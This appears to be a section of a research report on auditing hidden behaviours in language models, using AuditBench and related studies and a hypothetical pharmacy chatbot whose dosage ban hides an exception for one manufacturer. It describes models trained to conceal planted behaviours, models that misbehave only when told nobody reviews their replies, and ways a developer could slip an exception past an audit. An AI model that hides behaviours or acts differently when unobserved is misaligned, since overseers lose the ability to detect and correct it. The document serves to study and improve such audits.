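### Success with each tool

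Black-box tools change only how the agent prompts the test model. With prefilling, the agent writes the start of the test model's reply. With user sampling, the test model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the test model continues plain text outside the chat format. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs and returns all the results to the agent. The agent can also read transcripts from Petri, a separate program that probes models for worrying behaviour.

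The five white-box tools, which use the model's activations, were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, the logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activations into likely next words) and two steering vectors. One vector was meant to make the model more honest, and the other to imitate a prefill that invites a confession.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
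| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The other four white-box tools average about 39%, calculated from the averages that Sheshadri and colleagues give for each group of models. Activation oracles and prefill steering did best of the four, while the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens added little.

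Scaffolded user sampling could be especially useful for finding a hidden exception. When chatting with the test models, the agent rarely noticed their special treatment of Anthropic researchers. But when the models wrote user messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated such users. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the SFT model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on demonstrations. The pharmacy's auditor could have the chatbot write customers' questions and look for a manufacturer's name that comes up too often.

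### Good evidence that did not help the agent

A tool that revealed the behaviour when tested alone did not always help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the agent seldom used the tools it had. In two thirds of the runs that offered the plain text completion tool, the agent never called it, which is why the scaffolded version did so much better.

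Some tools also misled the agent. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated them. With Petri's transcripts, the agent's success at identifying a model that defers to mistaken users rose from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But its success on animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37, because it relied on the transcripts and explored less on its own.

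In other cases, the agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Petri's summaries of one model described enthusiasm that grew during the conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agent reported sycophancy. Similarly, an auditor who saw a list of words such as "medicine" and "pharmacist" might report a ban on all medical advice when the rule covers only doses.

### Training on documents and on demonstrations

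How the team trained a test model mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the SFT models trained on documents, but in only 22.2% on the KTO models trained on demonstrations. On the KTO models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Among the models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the SFT models and 82.6% on the KTO models. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations.

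The likely reason is that a model trained on documents has learned to write descriptions of its own behaviour, which text completion elicits, while a model trained on demonstrations has learned only the behaviour. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, note that models trained on demonstrations rarely describe their behaviour even before any training against confession. They take this as a sign that these models lack introspective access to it.

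Developers normally make a vector-encoded rule from demonstrations (example questions and refusals). The pharmacy's auditor should therefore expect results closer to 31% than to 58% and discount any method that has succeeded only on models trained on documents.

### Later results on the same models

Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in their KTO data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the model's reply should have been, so the affected models sometimes invented a user's answer and replied to it. The team corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The agent's success rates given above are the corrected ones, so they aren't exactly comparable with results that other groups compared with the original figures.

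Introspection adapters score 59%, which is higher than every tool in the original results. But the best tool in the corrected results scores 58.0%, so it is no longer clear that the adapters are ahead.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better honesty vector. With it, the agent succeeded in about 83% to 91% of runs on the models trained on documents, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original honesty vector. The original vector therefore scored poorly partly because of how it was built. The new vector does about as well as scaffolded text completion on the same kind of model, but the experiment did not include models trained on demonstrations.

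A method that works on the weights also did poorly on those models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest singular direction of each weight change, which greatly improved detection for models trained on documents but left it near the baseline for the others.

Two other results come from tests without the agent, so their scores can't be ranked against the ones above. The forum post *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b* tested natural language autoencoders by giving their descriptions to a language model that guessed the behaviour. With one way of selecting descriptions, the success rate was 0.40 for models not trained against confession, 0.31 for those trained against it with SFT and zero for those trained with KTO. Prasanna and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Llama to imitate each test model's answers to everyday requests. When the test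 models were SFT models trained on documents, the copies confessed in 65% of replies on average when asked directly, compared with 22% for the originals. The gain was much smaller for KTO models.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, check a suspicion instead of searching for one. They train the model on open examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only a small random share of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn to show it openly sooner than one that doesn't. The score is

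R = e(p) / e(1)

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share p of the parameters, and e(1) is the result when all of them can change. The method separated seven AuditBench models based on Qwen 3 14B from the unmodified Qwen, most clearly when p was 10% to 20%. Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven because they showed their behaviour clearly to begin with.

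They also made five models that misbehaved only if the system prompt said that nobody would review the replies. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from clean ones, but limited training distinguished them without using the trigger. The pharmacy's auditor could train the chatbot on replies that give painkiller doses and measure how quickly it learns to give them. The auditor would need to compare it with a second chatbot that has the same ban but no exception, because the base model gives such doses readily and any version of it may relearn them quickly.

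### How far the results apply to a ban

AuditBench tests whether an auditor can name a behaviour, which is easier than describing what a rule forbids. Using chat alone, the agent identified the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, so a refusal with an obvious theme is not hard to notice. But the agent did not have to say whether the model would help with a mousetrap or a fishing trip. Its instructions also list standard refusals as "definitely not the quirk", so it could easily dismiss a dosage ban as one of those.

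The agent may submit nine invented behaviours along with the true one without penalty, and it knows that every test model has a planted behaviour. Models without one can also produce plausible false leads. When Prasanna and colleagues pressed the unmodified Llama to name its hidden goals, 9% of its replies matched the description of a model that wants users to become attached to it.

All 56 AuditBench models store their behaviour in LoRA adapters. Steering vectors appear only as tools for the auditor, and soft prompts don't appear at all. The pharmacy's auditor, unlike the agent, can also switch the rule off, because it is in a separate file. Most bans are not secret, and a chatbot that refuses to give doses will usually admit it. AuditBench's models are trained not to admit their behaviour, which makes them harder to audit than an ordinary chatbot, though perhaps not harder than finding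 an exception that someone wants to hide.

### Scoring an audit of a prohibition

An equivalent test for vector-encoded rules would start with an answer key. The developer's intended rule won't do, because training may have produced a different one. The examiners should instead use the refusals that the rule adds on a large set of questions. They would then give the auditor's description to a reader who has no access to the chatbot and must predict those added refusals. Three scores follow:

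- **Missed prohibitions:** questions that the rule makes the model refuse, but the reader expects it to answer.
- **Invented prohibitions:** questions that the reader expects the rule to block, but it doesn't.
- **Boundary errors:** pairs of similar questions, only one of which the rule blocks, where the reader gets either one wrong.

The table shows invented results for 400 questions. The pharmacy's rule blocks 100 of them, and 50 pairs lie along its boundary.

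| Auditor's description (invented data) | Missed, of 100 | Invented, of 300 | Boundary errors, of 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all questions about medicines | 0 | 120 | 50 |
| Refuses questions about children's doses | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Refuses to say how much medicine to take | 8 | 5 | 9 |

A lenient grader might accept all three descriptions. The first covers every refusal, but it fails on every pair because it predicts a refusal for both prompts. Refusal discovery already counts missed topics against a published list, but a list of topics doesn't give a testable boundary between refused and allowed requests.

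Parts of this scheme already exist. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined models that follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. An agent infers the rule and is scored on how well it predicts new decisions. They also planted medical biases in models, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients, and measured each bias with questions that did or did not include the feature that triggers it. In the pharmacy example, the examiners could likewise ask for the dose of the favoured painkiller and of a rival product in otherwise identical words.

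Evaluations should score hidden exceptions separately, since an exception that affects one question in 50,000 would hardly change the other totals. The auditor should have to name the manufacturer to get credit. *Distill to Detect* (2026) sets a similar standard for hidden preferences, accepting "preference for owls" but not a report that the model seems biased.

Some of the test chatbots should have no exception, some should have no added rule, and auditors should be allowed to answer "none". *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) includes five harmless models alongside eight harmful ones. The UK AI Security Institute's contest also mixed its two sandbagging models with three harmless ones, and according to *Diff Mining* (2026), the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. The examiners must also make sure that only the behaviour reveals the answer. In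 *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), the researchers checked that each flawed model returned its answers in the same form as its clean counterpart.

To compare storage formats, the examiners would use the same examples to make a soft prompt, a steering vector and a LoRA adapter for each rule. The model would probably refuse somewhat different questions with each version, so each would need its own answer key.

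## Keeping a readable policy and a record beside the vector

Decoding a vector-encoded rule is hard because the auditor starts from the finished numbers. The developer derived them from something more readable, such as a written policy, a set of example questions with the desired replies, or a guard model's verdicts. If the pharmacy's developer keeps that material and hands it over with the file, the auditor can read it and check whether it produces the numbers in use.

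The contents of the record depend on the kind of rule. For a steering vector computed from averages, the record needs only the example prompts, the layer, the token position and the run-time settings. For a soft prompt or a LoRA adapter, it also needs the starting values, the order of the examples, the random seed and the software versions. For a rule distilled from a guard model, as in TV-DiSP, the record must also include the guard, because the training prompts have no labels.

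### Adapters generated from written policies

The record would be simplest if the text alone determined the numbers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, come close to this with a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network. Its input is a choice from eight written policies on harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy and intellectual property. It works in three steps:

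1. A frozen embedding model turns each policy into a vector.
2. Trained attention layers combine the vectors of the chosen policies into one, while a mask hides the others.
3. A small network turns the combined vector into the matrices B and A of a LoRA adapter, which every layer of the base model shares.

The method is for providers whose users need different rules, for instance because of age or country. Eight policies allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations, too many to train a separate model for each. Putting the chosen policies in the prompt avoids this training, but a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 2,082 tokens per request this way, compared with 577 using a generated adapter.

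To make training data, Pathmanathan and Huang had the base model answer harmful requests with all eight policies in its prompt, all but the relevant one, only the relevant one, or none. They then trained the hypernetwork to produce adapters that make the model give the same answers without any policy text in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of safe replies to new requests, as classified by Llama Guard 3 8B.

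| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.8 | 80.0 |
| Policies in the prompt | 87.5 | 93.6 |
| Model trained on the policies | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Generated adapter | 90.1 | 97.6 |

The generated adapters did at least as well as the alternatives, but the study did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

Masking a policy makes it appear less often in the model's written reasoning but doesn't remove it, and can make other policies appear more often. When Pathmanathan and Huang masked the misinformation and privacy policies on the 7B model, the number of replies whose written reasoning considered misinformation fell from 266 to 61, and the number for privacy fell from 172 to 81. The number for sexual content hardly changed. When they masked privacy and sexual content instead, the number for misinformation rose from 266 to 359. The model also often kept refusing requests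 in a masked category, which they attribute to the base model's own safety training. An auditor therefore can't treat the list of selected policies as a list of what the model refuses.

All the tests used combinations of the eight policies from training, so they don't show whether the adapter would enforce a new sentence about doses if the pharmacy gave one to the hypernetwork.

### Rebuilding the numbers from the record

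A generated adapter would be easy to check against its record. The auditor would run the hypernetwork on the recorded text and mask, then compare the product BA with that of the deployed adapter. This involves no training or random sampling, so the two products should match apart from rounding errors. A mismatch would show that someone had edited the adapter or used a different policy. Pathmanathan and Huang did not try this check, but it follows from how the method works.

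Recomputing a steering vector is almost as easy, since the auditor only has to run the recorded prompts and average the activations again. Trained soft prompts and adapters are harder to reproduce. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and these differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Unless the developer fixed the order of every calculation, an honest rerun will probably produce different numbers.

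In that case, the auditor can compare behaviour instead. Suppose the auditor retrains the pharmacy's adapter 19 times and tests all 20 versions on the same 1,000 questions near the boundary of the dosage ban. Each retrained version differs from the majority answer on 2% to 5% of the questions, while the deployed one differs on 11%. If the deployed adapter came from the same training process as the others, it would have a one in 20 chance of differing the most. With four retrained versions, the chance would be one in five. The extra runs need not be expensive, since Goel and colleagues trained adapters for a small model for less than two cents each.

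A successful rebuild shows only that the record produces the rule, so any exception in the record will pass the check. If the training examples include dosage answers for one manufacturer's painkiller, every retrained version will learn that exception. The auditor can search the examples for product names, which is much easier than finding a name in the weights. But reading the examples doesn't always reveal what a model will learn from them, as with the model that learned to prefer cats from number sequences.

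The exception could also be in the hypernetwork itself. A developer could train it so that an innocent policy on doses always yields an adapter that favours one manufacturer. The auditor would rebuild the same adapter and find nothing wrong. The record therefore has to include the hypernetwork's training data as well as the policy text.

Someone could also add an exception to an adapter after honest training. Comparing behaviour would miss an exception that affected only one question in 50,000, because retrained versions differ from one another by much more than that.

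### A verdict that names a clause

Developers can also keep the policy in words at run time and move only the reasoning into vectors. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) do this in *LPG* with a guard model built on Qwen3 4B, which reads a written policy and decides whether a conversation breaks it. Some guards write out their reasoning first, which is slow. LPG (Latent Policy Guardrail) replaces the written reasoning with ten vectors, four about the user's intent and six about the relevant clauses. A small network produces each vector from the model's latest top-layer activation, and the model receives that vector as its next input. The model writes only its verdict in words, for example "unsafe, policy 3".

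Averaged over two test collections, LPG classified 84.5% of the conversations correctly and took about 0.75 seconds per conversation. A version of Qwen3 4B that writes out its reasoning got 71.1% right and took 8.4 seconds. LPG scored 96.9% on the collection where a single clause decides each case and 72.2% on the harder one, whose policies average about 14 clauses.

The citation could help the pharmacy's auditor, but these scores measure only whether the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict was correct, so a correct verdict that cites the wrong clause gets full marks. Even the right clause may not be the reason for the verdict, because a guard could base its verdict on the general subject and then pick the clause that fits best.

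Li, Zhao and Xiao ran a good test of this on other models. They removed only the clauses that a conversation violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict, and counted how often the model changed its verdict. Qwen3 4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version in 82%. DynaGuard 8B, a guard trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36%, so most of its verdicts evidently did not depend on the clause that was supposed to justify them.

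The study does not give this figure for LPG. Its harder collection does include some conversations with clauses removed, along with policies in shuffled order. These changes lowered LPG's accuracy from 73.9% to 72.2%, while a smaller DynaGuard's fell from 71.8% to 59.5%. LPG's small drop is encouraging, but the removed clauses affected only 30% of the unsafe examples, so LPG could have ignored many of the removals without losing much accuracy.

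The ten vectors may also not hold a real deliberation, because LPG learned them from reasoning that a larger model wrote to justify the correct verdict and clause, which it had already been given. During training, extra networks turned the vectors back into short summaries, but the finished system leaves them out. An overseer could ask the developer to keep these networks, but the summaries would need the same checks as any verbalizer's descriptions.

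If the pharmacy used such a guard and it blocked a question about sunscreen under the dosage clause, the auditor could delete that clause and ask again. If the guard still blocked the question, the clause was not the cause, or not the only one. The auditor can't run this test on a rule encoded in a vector, because the vector can be weakened or removed as a whole but has no separate clauses to delete.

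### Checking which file is running

A record is useful only if it belongs to the file in use. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, found that public LoRA adapters often fail much simpler checks. They were studying how to combine adapters, not safety rules, and applied two tests. The base model named in the adapter's settings must be exactly the one in use, and the total size of the weight change must exceed 1:

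√(Σ ‖sBA‖²) > 1

The sum runs over all the adapted matrices, and s is the scaling factor.

Of 80 adapters drawn from search results for two base models, only six passed. Among the 62 that loaded properly, 41 were labelled for a different base model and 11 made almost no change. A user could therefore easily pick the wrong adapter, but these figures don't measure how many adapters are defective, since many of the mismatched ones would work well on the model they were made for.

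Both faults could disable a dosage ban. One adapter, advertised as a coding specialist, had a total size of only 0.02 and chose the same next word as the base model on all ten test prompts. A safety adapter that small would probably forbid nothing. Another adapter was listed for Llama 3.1 but had been trained on Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues added it to a combination of four sound adapters, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. Its effect on the ten short prompts looked no more unusual than that of the sound adapters, and only the base-model check revealed the fault.

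The minimum adapter size is less well supported than the study suggests. Aharon and colleagues say that any minimum from 0.1 to 1.5 gives the same decisions, but one of their four accepted adapters has a size of 1.07 and would fail at 1.5. A narrow safety rule might also need only a small change. The auditor should treat a small size as a reason to check whether the adapter adds any refusals, not as proof that it is faulty.

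The researchers identified the exact files by publishing part of each file's SHA-256 hash, a 64-digit code that a standard program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different code. The auditor can record the hash of the pharmacy's adapter and check later that the file is still the same. The run-time settings and the base model need hashes too.

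Aharon and colleagues printed only the first 16 digits of the hash, which is enough to detect accidents but not a dishonest developer. Someone who prepares both a harmless file and a harmful one can make their first 16 digits match in about 2³² (four billion) attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage. Matching all 64 digits is not feasible. Saving the same adapter in another format changes the hash, so the auditor then has to compare the products BA.

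A hash covers only the file the auditor receives, and the pharmacy could run a different one. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could rule this out. The pharmacy publishes a hash of the base model, adapter and settings, then proves that files with this hash gave a particular reply to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the files. Producing a proof takes far more computation than writing the reply, so the pharmacy would probably prove only a sample of replies. The auditor should choose that sample after the replies have gone out. Otherwise, the pharmacy could use the approved adapter only for those questions.

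None of these checks shows what the rule forbids. Aharon and colleagues call their tests necessary but not sufficient, and note that the tests don't address backdoors. An adapter with a hidden exception can have the right base model, a normal size, a matching hash and a valid proof for every reply.

Some legal duties to keep records are broad enough to cover these files. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, once those duties apply, to document their training data and methods and how they used or modified pre-trained systems, among other things. The Act does not mention soft prompts, steering vectors or LoRA adapters by name, and a pharmacy's customer chatbot may not count as high-risk. An overseer who wants the example prompts behind a steering vector would be wise to demand them by contract.

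### Models that misapply written rules

A serious objection to this record-keeping is that a written policy does not settle what a model will do either. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave language models a conversation and a written policy and asked which rules the conversation broke. The test has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including specialised advice, and three policies for each conversation. The first policy contains separate rules, about 16 on average. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The third has about 33 rules, written in invented terms that the policy defines.

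The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model named exactly the rules that were broken. GPT-OSS-Safeguard is an open model from OpenAI, built to apply written policies.

| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| The same model, asked about one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

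An exact match is demanding because one mistake in 29 rules makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judged each of n rules correctly with the same probability q, independently of the others, its score would be qⁿ. On that assumption, GPT-5.5 would have judged about 96% of individual rules correctly with the first two policies and 94% with the third. The longer list could explain most of GPT-5.5's fall from 54.0% to 35.3%. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the test, because language models wrote the policies and decided the correct answers, and human experts agreed with just over 90% of the answers they reviewed. Newer models may also do better.

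The mistakes are still relevant to a dosage ban. With separate rules, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the sentence negated it. With the second policy, most models made more mistakes on exceptions than on any other kind of rule, often because one phrase seemed to trigger an exception that the rest of the conversation ruled out. If the pharmacy's policy allowed the chatbot to repeat a dose printed on the customer's own prescription, a model might apply that exception to anyone who mentioned a doctor.

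Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B went from 2.0% to 42.3% on the second policy when it received one rule at a time, together with that rule's exceptions and conditions. The pharmacy could make its written policy work better by reorganising it, without changing what it forbids.

Some policies leave gaps on purpose. In February 2025, OpenAI said that a section of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, covered every reason for them to refuse. In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

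In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage warning against both following instructions only literally and deciding privately what someone "really" wants. According to the passage, models should also avoid both errors when reading the Model Spec itself. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. An auditor most needs examples of difficult cases because they lie along the boundary of the forbidden set.

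Judgment is useful where strictly following a ban would fail the customer, such as when a parent writes that a toddler has just swallowed half a bottle of ibuprofen syrup and the chatbot only refuses to discuss amounts. But a policy that relies on judgment makes refusals harder to predict from its text. OpenAI also says that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version of its Model Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

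### What text gives an overseer

The auditor has to test the chatbot to find out what it refuses, whether the pharmacy writes its ban in words or stores it in a vector. The main advantage of a written policy is that the auditor can call a refusal a mistake. If the policy forbids only dosage advice, for example, the chatbot is wrong to refuse a question about sunscreen. With the vector alone, that refusal is part of what the rule forbids, and the developer could say that the rule was always meant to cover sunscreen.

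People can also judge a written policy before anyone runs the model. A pharmacist who reads "Do not tell customers how much of a medicine to take" can object that it leaves out emergencies, and a lawyer can compare it with the law on medical advice. Neither they nor anyone else outside the company could do this by reading a vector's 4,096 decimal numbers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly presents a public document as a way for more people to understand and help shape AI.

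Changes are also easier to find in text. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec within five days of the update, without access to the models' weights. One change moved a principle on controlling and communicating side effects from a level that users cannot override to one that they can. An auditor can subtract one version of a steering vector from another just as quickly, but would then have to work out what the difference does.

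A written policy can also be reused when the pharmacy replaces its base model. The old vector won't fit the new model, so the developer has to make another. If the old vector is the only record of the ban, the developer has to infer the ban from the old chatbot's answers and may copy its mistakes, such as the refusals about sunscreen. With a written policy, the developer can work from what the pharmacy intended, although the new model may interpret the words differently.

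The pharmacy can keep the speed of a vector-encoded rule and still have these advantages if it stores the policy, the training record and the test results with the file. It should also state in advance that the policy text takes priority wherever the two disagree, meaning the text and the chatbot. Any disagreement the auditor finds is then a fault for the developer to correct, and the pharmacy cannot resolve it by rewriting the policy to match the chatbot.
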